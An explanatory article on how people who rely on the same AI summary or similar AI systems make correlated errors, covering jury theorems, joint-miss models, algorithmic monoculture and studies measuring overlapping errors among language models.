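# Correlated errors among people who rely on the same AI-generated information

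## What are correlated errors, and why do groups depend on avoiding them?

Organisations often ask several people to check the same decision so that one can catch what another misses. This works only if they do not all miss the same thing. Errors are correlated when people make them on the same cases more often than they would by chance, which can happen when everyone gets their information from the same AI system.

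Suppose a chemical plant wants to restart a production line after repairs. The inspection file runs to 300 pages, so an AI system condenses it to two, and a process engineer, a safety officer and the plant manager each read the summary before they sign the restart form. Page 212 of the file records that a pressure-relief valve failed its test, but the summary leaves this out. All three are competent and read carefully, yet none of them reports the valve because they don't know about the failed test. Their three signatures therefore provide no check on the valve.

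### Error rates and overlap

A reviewer's *error rate* is the share of cases the reviewer gets wrong. An engineer who overlooks 100 of 1,000 hazards has an error rate of 10%. Two reviewers are *independent* if an error by one on a case makes an error by the other no more or less likely. The chance that both are wrong is then the product of their error rates. If a safety officer also misses 10% of hazards, independently of the engineer, the officer will miss about 10 of the 100 that the engineer overlooked, so about 10 of the 1,000 hazards get past both. A third independent reviewer with the same error rate would reduce that number to about 1.

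*Error correlation* is how much more often two judges are wrong on the same cases than their separate error rates would produce by chance. If the engineer and the officer still miss 100 hazards each, chance alone would make 10 of these the same hazards, but suppose 70 are. For two judges with equal error rates, the usual correlation coefficient is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess. Here that is (70 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 0.67, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means identical errors. Neither person's error rate has changed, so a record of how often each of them is wrong would not reveal the problem.

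A *joint miss* happens when everyone who could have raised a problem fails to see it. The valve is an example. The pair with 70 overlapping errors has 70 joint misses per 1,000 hazards.

Even without a shared source, people can miss the same cases because of *shared difficulty*, meaning that some cases are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on who should test AI-written software, credits the idea to Eckhardt and Lee's model of why separate teams make the same mistakes. Suppose 800 of 1,000 hazards are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each reader has a 50% chance of missing each of the other 200. Each reader's error rate is still 10%, but two readers will both miss about 50 hazards, even though neither influences the other.

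| Each reader misses 100 of 1,000 hazards | Two readers both miss | Three readers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10 | 1 |
| Shared difficulty (200 hard hazards) | 50 | 25 |
| Identical errors | 100 | 100 |

The remedy depends on the cause. Removing the AI system would not help people find a hazard that is obscure in the original file, but it would probably have kept the group from missing the valve, which any of the three could have noticed on page 212.

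### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known account of what groups gain from independence is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that all members have the same chance of being right, that this chance is better than even, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, as an odd-numbered group (which cannot tie) grows, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty, because it becomes less likely that more than half the members are wrong at once. If each member is right 70% of the time, a group of three is right 78% of the time, a group of five 84% and a group of eleven 92%.

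Votes can violate the independence condition even when voters do not influence one another, as in a secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes the temptation to assume otherwise. Voters who never meet may still hear the same witness, learn the same methods or sit in the same hot room, and these common causes make their votes correlated. The correlation is usually positive, because one voter's mistake is a sign that the evidence may be misleading, and misleading evidence makes other voters' mistakes more likely too.

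Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, showed how shared evidence changes the theorem. In their model, the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence they share. Jurors may read that evidence differently, but their mistakes are independent. In a larger jury, those mistakes tend to cancel out, so the majority converges on the best possible reading. That reading can still be wrong, for example if the wind carried an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. A larger jury is then more likely to reach the wrong verdict. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict therefore approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in one case in ten, adding jurors cannot raise their reliability above 90%. In the version published in 2004, Dietrich and List argued that this limit applies to many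 expert panels and arguably all courtroom juries.

Votes are often independent once the evidence is held fixed. But the theorem then requires each voter to be right more often than not even when the evidence is misleading, which is when voters tend to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four senses of "independent", and which one applies depends on circumstances such as the evidence that people perceive in common.

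People who read only an AI summary resemble the jury in this model, except that they could in principle look at other evidence. Legal norms forbid jurors to look for evidence outside the courtroom, but the limit on the plant's three reviewers comes from the way they work, and the engineer could have opened the file.

### Second readers, committees and sign-off chains

Many workplaces, including hospital pharmacies, rely on the same multiplication of error rates for safety. *Double-Checking* (David U, 2003) reprints a calculation from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American body that works to prevent medication errors. If 5% of prescriptions leave the dispenser with an error, and a second person misses 5% of errors, then only 0.25% of prescriptions reach the patient with an error. The calculation is right only if the second person misses 5% of the particular errors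 that the first person makes.

This is why ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* advises two people to work separately, neither knowing the other's result. A nurse who holds up a syringe, announces the dose and then asks a colleague to check it has already influenced the colleague's answer. Working separately protects against some errors better than others. Both documents distinguish errors that arise in one person's head, such as a slip in arithmetic, from those that arise in the surroundings, such as a confusing label or a screen that does not show decimal points well. A second person will rarely repeat the slip but may easily misread the same label. An omission from an AI summary is also an error in the surroundings, so two people can follow the rules for an independent check and both miss it.

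Sign-off chains, in which a proposal needs everyone's approval, also rely on errors being independent. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared such chains with arrangements in which any one approval is enough, and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) notes that their comparison assumed independent errors. Take three people who each wrongly approve 10% of bad proposals and wrongly reject 10% of good ones. If their errors are independent, the chain approves 1 in 1,000 bad proposals but blocks 27% of good ones. If all three err on exactly the same proposals, it approves 10% of bad proposals and blocks 10% of good ones. The organisation then loses fewer good proposals but approves a hundred times as many bad ones, which the three signatures were presumably meant to stop.

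Condorcet described this problem for committees that vote by majority, and legislators have built on the same logic. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, which forbid anyone to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rules make an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under the law. The article does not require the two people to look at different evidence.

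### How AI becomes a common cause

Errors become correlated most directly when several people read the same AI output, such as a summary (as at the plant), a risk score, a translation or a transcript. An omission in that output reaches all of them at once. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) describes a flawed AI assistant in a team of operators as a common source of biased information that removes the independence on which the team's statistical advantage depends.

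People can also query the same system separately. The engineer and the safety officer might each upload the inspection file to the same chatbot and ask about it. Their answers will differ somewhat, because their questions differ and because such systems usually choose their words partly at random. A mistake caused by this randomness may appear in only one answer, but one caused by the system's training, such as a tendency to skip test results in scanned tables, is likely to appear in both, even though the two people seem to have made separate enquiries. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, regards many individuals privately consulting one authoritative, always available source as a new form of social influence.

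Switching to different systems does not necessarily help, because they may have similar faults. Spiro suggests this is because developers train their models on overlapping portions of the public internet, tune them by similar methods on human feedback, and build them on the same basic architecture. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of large-scale AI failures, adds shared instructions and operating conditions, and notes that systems do not need to coordinate to have similar faults.

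People who consult several AI systems for reassurance can be misled if the systems have similar faults. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel of advisers looks the same to the user whether all of them are right or all of them are wrong. If three systems are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right about 98% of the time. If their errors are identical, a unanimous answer is right 80% of the time, the same as one system's answer.

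A person may also rely on AI text without knowing it. Suppose the plant manager distrusts AI summaries and asks the engineer for a memo instead. The engineer, short of time, pastes in two paragraphs from the summary, and the manager takes them for an experienced colleague's own reading of the file. When the safety officer, who did read the summary, reports the same conclusion, the manager counts two opinions in favour of a restart. Treating two pieces of advice as separate evidence when they rest on the same information is called *correlation neglect*. The manager has not been careless and would honestly say that AI played no part in the decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats a particular person's independence from a particular machine as something to measure, and warns that the way an organisation arranges its reviews can easily destroy it.

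### The difference from groupthink

Groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis made popular in the 1970s, is a fault in how a group deliberates. Members of a close-knit group value agreement so much that they keep their doubts to themselves or talk one another out of them. Groupthink requires contact between members, but people who rely on a shared source can make the same error without talking to each other. The three reviewers could work in different countries and not know one another's names.

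The usual remedies for groupthink therefore help less here. A secret ballot, or a chair who speaks last, can bring out unspoken doubts, but none of the reviewers had a doubt about the valve. Discussion is also less useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation helps largely because members bring sources that the others lack. Three people with the same two-page summary have little new information to share.

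When two people make the same error, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether both already held it privately or one copied it from the other. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a modelling framework for organisations made up of people and AI agents, distinguishes these cases and shows that a public record of the two people's decisions can hide the difference. A record of what each person thought before seeing the other's view makes it possible to tell the cases apart.

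### Terms from neighbouring fields

In *algorithmic monoculture*, many decision-makers use the same algorithm or near copies of it. The name comes from farming, where a single pathogen can attack an entire crop when all the plants are alike (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*).

In engineering, a *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause makes several safeguards fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary uses emergency diesel generators as an example. A nuclear plant has more than one in case one fails, but bad fuel oil can disable them all. The failures need not look alike. In one of the NRC's examples, a plugged radiator prevents one generator from starting and makes another fail while running. People misled by the same summary may likewise make different mistakes.

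*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. An error in a shared source does harm only when people accept it, and automation bias makes them more likely to do so.

An *escalation procedure* is a rule that sends a case to a higher or additional reviewer after a trigger, such as an alarm or a disagreement. A joint miss provides no such trigger. The restart form shows three approvals and no comments, so a rule that refers disputed restarts to head office would not apply.

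## Can a shared AI make each person more accurate and the group less safe?

It can. If an AI system misses fewer hazards than people do, a reviewer who relies on it will usually miss fewer too. But reviewers who rely on the same system tend to miss the same hazards, so a group that depended on one person to catch what another overlooked may let more through than it did without the AI. Whether it does depends on how good the AI is, how often reviewers follow it, how many reviewers there are and how the organisation combines their judgements.

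### A model of joint misses

Return to the plant, where several reviewers have the same AI summary of an inspection file. Whether they all miss a given hazard depends on three probabilities:

- *e* is the chance that the AI omits the hazard from the summary.
- *a* is the chance that a reviewer follows the summary, and so misses the hazard if the summary omits it and reports it otherwise.
- *m* is the chance that a reviewer who reads the file instead overlooks the hazard there.

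Each reviewer decides separately whether to follow the summary, and those who read the file make independent errors.

If the summary omits the hazard, a reviewer can miss it by following the summary or by reading the file and overlooking it. The chance of this is a + (1 − a)m. If the summary includes the hazard, only someone who reads the file can miss it, with probability (1 − a)m. Within each case the reviewers' misses are independent, so the chance that all *n* of them miss the hazard is the individual chance raised to the power *n*. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives:

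P(all miss) = e[a + (1 − a)m]ⁿ + (1 − e)[(1 − a)m]ⁿ

Suppose the AI omits 5% of hazards, reviewers follow it 70% of the time, and a reviewer working from the file misses 20%. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a study. With the AI, each reviewer's miss rate falls from 20% to 9.5%, of which 3.5 points come from following a faulty summary and 6 from misreading the file. In this model, following the AI helps a reviewer whenever the AI's omission rate is lower than the reviewer's own miss rate.

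At the plant, any one reviewer can stop the restart, so a hazard gets through only if every reviewer misses it. The AI lowers the chance of this from 4% to 3.2% with two reviewers, but raises it from 0.8% to 2.2% with three.

| Reviewers | All miss, no AI | All miss, shared AI | Majority misses, no AI | Majority misses, shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9.5% | 20% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.2% | – | – |
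| 3 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 10.4% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.3% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| 7 | 0.001% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 4.7% |

Without the AI, each extra reviewer catches 80% of the hazards that the others miss. When reviewers use the AI, nearly all the hazards that several people miss are ones its summary omitted, and an extra reviewer catches only 24% of those. A small group therefore catches more hazards with the AI, but as the group grows, reviewers soon do better without it.

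The harm comes from sharing one summary. If each of the three reviewers had a separate AI system with the same 5% omission rate and independent errors, each would still miss 9.5% of hazards, but only 0.09% of hazards would get past all three. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this overlap by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. For the three reviewers sharing one summary, the ratio is about 26.

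Some committees act only when more than half their members see a problem. Under this rule, the AI reduces misses from 10.4% to 5.3% for a group of three reviewers but increases them from 3.3% to 4.7% for a group of seven. Beyond five reviewers, adding more people who share the AI makes the majority miss slightly more hazards. Each reviewer misses 76% of the hazards that the summary omits, so as the group grows, the majority misses almost all of those hazards and almost no others, and its error rate approaches the AI's 5%.

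Researchers who study animal groups know this pattern. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* explains that as a group grows, its accuracy first rises because it pools more opinions, then falls because the information everyone shares dominates the vote. According to *The wisdom of stalemates*, majority accuracy peaks at a finite group size if members use their own information with a probability below 1 divided by twice its reliability. In the example, that threshold is 1/(2 × 0.8), or 62.5%, and reviewers read the file only 30% of the time. *Majority rules*, a review of research on how people learn from majorities, credits the small-group result to Kao and Couzin and says it doesn't contradict Condorcet's theorem, because dependence between opinions probably causes it.

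### Which assumptions drive the result?

The most important assumption is that the reviewers' errors were independent before they used the AI. Suppose instead that 40% of hazards are hard, and that a person reading the file misses half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each person still misses 20% of hazards, but all three now miss the same 5% without any AI. If the AI's omissions are all hard hazards, and still amount to 5% of all hazards, the share that all three people miss falls to 3.2% with the AI, so it makes the group safer. A shared system does the most damage to groups whose members' errors were largely independent, and shared difficulty may mean that many groups were less independent than they thought.

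The group's safety also depends on how often people follow the AI. With the original inputs, three reviewers are safer as a group with the AI if each follows it less than about 37% of the time. At 20%, all three miss the same hazard 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% without the AI. If they still follow it 70% of the time, the AI would have to omit no more than about 1.8% of hazards, instead of 5%, for the group to be as safe as without it.

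The model also assumes that people decide separately when to follow the summary. But a tight deadline, for example, could push all three towards it on the same day. If all three always make the same choice between following the summary and reading the file, the chance of a joint miss is 3.7%.

Reviewers who each run the AI themselves share the errors that come from its training, but not necessarily the random ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) makes the same distinction for joint misses among algorithms, which it calls conjunctive errors. If the training data contain no examples from a small group of qualified applicants, every model trained on those data may reject them, and rerunning the training will not help much. Suppose half of the plant AI's omissions are random and half recur in every run. Three reviewers with separate summaries would then all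 miss the same 1.1% of hazards, which is half the rate when they share one summary but more than the 0.8% without AI.

The model leaves out false alarms. If anyone in a group can stop a restart, the group will stop some safe ones, and an AI that prevented enough of these mistakes might be worth a few more joint misses. The model also holds *m* fixed, although people who usually rely on a summary may become worse at reading the file.

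### The effective number of opinions

The *effective number of opinions* in a group of correlated judges is the number of independent judges who would provide the same amount of information. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and put upper bounds on the information the set can provide.

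A common formula follows from the way errors average out. If *n* judges make independent errors, each with variance σ² (a measure of spread), the variance of their average error is σ²/n. If the mean correlation between pairs of judges is *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The group is therefore as precise as this many independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

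The effective number of judges falls from *n* when *r* is 0 to 1 when *r* is 1. For any positive *r*, it can never exceed 1/r, no matter how many judges are added. The formula works best when all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine AI systems that grade text and found that they were worth about two independent ones.

In the plant example, the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of about 0.27. Three reviewers are then equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, seven are equivalent to 2.7, and a group of any size is equivalent to at most 3.7.

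The effective number of reviewers describes how well their average performs, so it is a poor guide to how often they all miss the same hazard. If 1.9 independent reviewers each missed 9.5% of hazards, multiplying their error rates would give a joint miss rate of about 1%, but the model gives 2.2%. An organisation that relies on at least one person raising the alarm needs to know how often everyone fails together, and the average correlation does not show this.

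### The beta-factor model in engineering

Reliability engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, as perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common-cause part, βλ, so β is the share of the component's failures that come from a common cause. When that cause occurs, every component fails, so adding more components does not reduce this part of the risk.

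At the plant, 3.5 of each reviewer's 9.5 points of error come from the AI, which makes β about 37%. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives sensors a β of 1% to 10%. With a β of 37%, the beta-factor model would put the joint miss rate at 3.5% or more, however many people signed the form. That is close to the 3.7% for reviewers who always follow the summary together, but too high for those who decide separately.

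The binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, is a closer match. Shocks occur at random, and each component fails in a shock with a fixed probability, independently of the others. An AI omission corresponds to a shock, and each reviewer fails with a probability of 76%. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the frequency of shocks is difficult to estimate in practice, because engineers must also record the shocks that caused no failures. An organisation would likewise have to record the AI errors that its reviewers caught.

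### Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem

Kleinberg and Raghavan used a model of hiring to show that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of a group's decisions even when conditions are normal and the algorithm is more accurate than each member's own judgement.

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

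Suppose the candidates are Ana, Ben and Cara, who would be worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Errors in the rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, so a larger factor means more accurate rankings. The factor is 2 for each firm's evaluator and 2.2 for the algorithm, so an evaluator ranks Ana first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

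| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 61.9 each. They would have got 62.1 each if both had kept their own evaluators. They do worse because of something that resembles a joint miss. Both firms pass over Ana more often when they share the algorithm (12.4% of the time) than when they use separate, less accurate rankings (11.6%).

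The proof of the general theorem has four steps.

1. Suppose the algorithm is only as accurate as an evaluator, and the first firm has used it. If the second firm also uses it, that firm must take the algorithm's second choice or lower. With an independent ranking, it may find its own first choice still available. The theorem requires that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is worth more on average than its second. Independence is then better for the second firm, which in the example gets 52.7 on average instead of 50.
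2. Now make the algorithm more accurate. A perfect algorithm would be worth sharing, so at some accuracy in between, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either method. In the example this happens at a factor of about 2.14, where the firm gets 61.6 either way.
3. The theorem also requires that a firm using its own evaluator does better against a less accurate rival, because a weaker rival leaves better candidates behind. A firm that gets 61.6 with its own evaluator against the algorithm would thus get more, 62.1, if the rival used an evaluator too. But 61.6 is also what each firm gets when both use the algorithm, so both would be better off without it.
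4. Make the algorithm very slightly more accurate again. Each firm now strictly prefers it, and the loss from sharing has not yet disappeared.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey longer. The loss is often small. In the example, it is a fraction of 1% and occurs only when the algorithm's factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. With a different kind of ranking error, they calculated a loss of about 4% in one case. With some patterns of error, the theorem's conditions fail, and sharing does no harm or is even preferable.

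In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that if firms choose their sources of advice in their own interest, the total value of the people they hire averages at least half of the best that any choice of sources could achieve. The result covers any number of firms and sources, but it requires each source to be more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The guarantee weakens as the advice becomes more systematically biased, and there is no guarantee if the bias can be arbitrarily large.

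### Hedden and Raghavan's reply

Raghavan later re-examined the case against shared algorithms with the philosopher Brian Hedden. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) compare monoculture with "polyculture", in which firms use different algorithms, and conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose.

The best-known objection is that monoculture shuts the same people out everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues worry about harm to applicants whom every employer rejects, whereas the 2021 theorem concerns harm to the firms. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs is roughly fixed, so about as many people end up without one under monoculture or polyculture. A candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the best candidate left for the next. In their example with three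 candidates, two firms and random rankings, each candidate ends up jobless in 2 of the 6 possible rankings under monoculture and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings under polyculture, which is one-third in both cases.

They also reject objections about people's control over their own prospects. They argue that a sensible shared algorithm would respond to new qualifications, so a rejected applicant could still do better next time. Sharing one algorithm might encourage applicants to game a single test, but under polyculture they could still pick one firm and game its test.

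Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about information more convincing. Several independent assessments contain more information than one, and groups that learn separately explore more. If a good candidate has an unlucky start, everyone who shares the same records may stop considering that person, while someone with different records might not. They prove a version of this for repeated choices between two options. If people always choose the option that currently looks best, then over a long enough period, those who share all their information are more likely to misjudge which option is better. Deliberate experimentation, which large online platforms already practise, reduces the problem.

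Even this objection applies only if the shared algorithm is about as good as each of the algorithms it replaces. A designer could instead combine those algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates, with firms that shared one noisy estimate of each candidate's value, firms that each had their own, and firms that shared the average of the separate estimates. The shared average led to the best hires, followed closely by the separate estimates, with the single shared estimate further behind. Each decision based on the shared average used all the available information, while each decision based on a separate estimate used only a small part of it.

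This shows what is possible in principle. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that the combined algorithm may be impractical to build, since its designer would have to keep asking every hiring manager for their judgement. They also note that the case for polyculture usually assumes independent errors, which is implausible for people as well as for algorithms. Hiring managers, for instance, share a tendency to overrate attractive candidates.

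### From hiring to warnings

The hiring results apply only partly to warnings. In the 2021 theorem, the loss arises because one firm hires a candidate and the other has to choose from further down a shared list. At the plant, the safety officer can still report a faulty valve after the engineer has reported it. The joint-miss model is therefore a better argument than the theorem for concern about warnings. The incentives are similar, though. A reviewer whose employer tracks individual error rates has good reason to follow an AI that cuts them from 20% to 9.5%, even if the group becomes less safe.

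Hedden and Raghavan's answer about exclusion does not apply well to warnings either. It depends on a fixed number of jobs, so that rejecting one person leaves an opening for another. They accept that if each firm hired everyone who scored above a set threshold, more people would find work under polyculture, but they set this case aside because it would mean that polyculture somehow created jobs. Warnings are much closer to that case, because there is no fixed number of hazards to report, and a hazard that every reviewer misses does not make room for the discovery of another. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice, which also differ from hiring in structure, to future work.

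Competition also offers less protection in safety reviews than in hiring. A firm can profit by finding good candidates whom a popular algorithm overlooks, so it has a reason to seek other information. A safety officer has less reason to do so, because reading all 300 pages of a file takes the officer's own time, while the benefit of finding a faulty valve goes mostly to other people. The guarantee of at least half the best value would also mean little here, even if it applied. When three reviewers adopt the AI, the share of hazards that at least one of them catches falls only from 99.2% to 97.8%, but the share that all three miss almost triples, from 0.8% to 2.2%.

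The objection about exploration does seem to apply. If an AI summary routinely leaves out an appendix of test results, and everyone reads only the summary, nobody learns that the appendix sometimes matters.

A plant could give all its reviewers one summary built from several AI systems. Averaging the systems' outputs could lose a correct warning that only one of them gave. A summary that listed every hazard found by any system would keep that warning but include more false alarms. To make three reviewers as safe as they were without AI, the summary would have to omit fewer than about 1.8% of hazards. Three systems that each omit 5% of hazards, with independent errors, would produce a combined summary that omits only about one hazard in 8,000. If all three omitted the same hazards, the summary would still omit 5%.

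## Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

AI systems from different companies often err on the same cases and give the same wrong answers, more than they would if their errors were independent. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from the systems and how much from questions that are hard for everyone.

An organisation might give each reviewer an AI system from a different company so that they don't all rely on the same source. If those systems omit the same hazards, the reviewers still share a source in effect, but they have no reason to suspect it.

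### How much the errors overlap

Two AI systems can both be wrong on a case and still give different answers, so anyone who compares them will see that at least one is mistaken. If they give the same wrong answer, the comparison is falsely reassuring.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models, the systems behind chatbots, make the same mistakes. They used results from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 13%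 for random picks.

When two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the researchers' regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both missed. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they would do so on about 74%.

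Random picking is a weak baseline, however. People who get the capital of Australia wrong mostly say Sydney, even if they have never met. Test writers choose wrong options that will tempt people, and a good model's few errors may be on the questions with the most tempting ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and that some questions are harder. Their main measure also covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it does not show how often both are wrong.

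Spiro looked at forecasts instead of test questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three different companies, each estimated the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro already knew the outcomes and defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77.

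Some of the questions dated back to 2019, so the answers might have been in the models' training data. To account for this, Spiro removed the 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with more than 95% confidence. The mean correlation on the other 414 questions was 0.78, so answers in the training data do not explain the result.

The definition of error is a bigger problem, because every model's error includes the same outcome. Two people who never read the questions and guessed a random number between 30% and 70% for each one would both be far too low on the questions that turned out "yes" and far too high on the rest. If half turned out "yes", their errors would have a correlation of about 0.95. The 0.77 correlation is therefore weak evidence that the models reason similarly. Spiro compares it with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range is from earlier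 research, not from people answering these 568 questions.

Another of Kim and colleagues' tests has a milder form of the problem. In that test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.65. But the researchers measured error against human ratings, so any quirk in a human rating counted as an error for every model that did not share it.

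Kohli measured joint failure more directly. Nine models from seven developers, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. Each model got 28% to 36% of the pairs wrong. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair, but they were all wrong on 51.

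Across the nine models, the mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the effective-number formula, their nine votes are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Kohli's comparison figure for human judges on this material is 5.79. A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 290 of them. On the other 29, someone who consulted all nine would have found complete agreement on the wrong answer. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the one most people gave. A third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, so a wrong answer could be one that a large minority of people had chosen. About half the errors on the 51 items were labeling something a contradiction when most people did not, which may reflect a stricter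 standard for what counts as a contradiction.

### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that different AI systems' mistakes overlap mostly because the same questions are hard for all of them. It is a working paper from a small group, published on the website Future Shock with a bot as co-author. The released data are not detailed enough for others to rerun the whole analysis.

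Zinner first compared 395 models on 27,842 questions using a measure called CAPA, for "chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement". Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised the measure and used it to show that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable, a trend that Kim and colleagues also found. It has this form:

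CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. Two such models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would both be right on 81% and give the same wrong answer on 0.3%, for a total of 81.3%. If they actually agree on 91% of questions, their CAPA is (91 − 81.3) / (100 − 81.3), or about 0.52. The median CAPA in Zinner's data was 0.498.

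Zinner then allowed for difficulty with a method from educational testing, the two-parameter item-response model. It predicts the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. If two models failed together more often than the formula predicts, the differences between their actual and predicted results would be positively correlated. The median correlation was −0.018, or practically zero.

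The weakness of this method is that it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If all 395 models had learned the same false fact, they would all fail every question about it. The method would rate those questions as extremely difficult, even if any schoolchild could answer them. It would therefore predict that every model would fail them and find no unexplained overlap. Removing a pattern common to all the models also tends to push the average leftover correlation towards zero, whatever caused the pattern.

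Zinner says that the adjustment does not prove independence. The result suggests that most pairs of models have little in common beyond what the whole population shares, but only about 4% of possible pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. When Zinner asked ten systems 1,500 new questions, a small overlap between systems from different families remained after the adjustment (0.068, interval 0.039 to 0.093).

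Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed about it. After sorting the items into three levels of difficulty, Kohli simulated nine judges who had the real models' accuracy at each level but made independent errors. Their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel's. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% when the items were sorted into ten levels. Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which removed every link between the models except difficulty. The mean correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

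| | What counts as overlap | Allowance for difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | None | 60% on Helm, against 33% for random picks |
| Spiro | Correlation of forecast errors | None | 0.77 |
| Kohli | Wrong on the same item | Disagreement among 100 people | 0.39, against 0.06 from difficulty alone |
| Zinner | Failing together more than predicted | Estimated from the models' own answers | −0.018 |

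Zinner and Kohli reach opposite conclusions largely because they define a hard question differently. Zinner treats a question as hard if models tend to fail it, and Kohli does so if people disagree about it. Both results could hold if models share blind spots that people lack. The two studies also use different tasks, and Kohli's levels of disagreement are a coarse measure that probably misses some of the difficulty.

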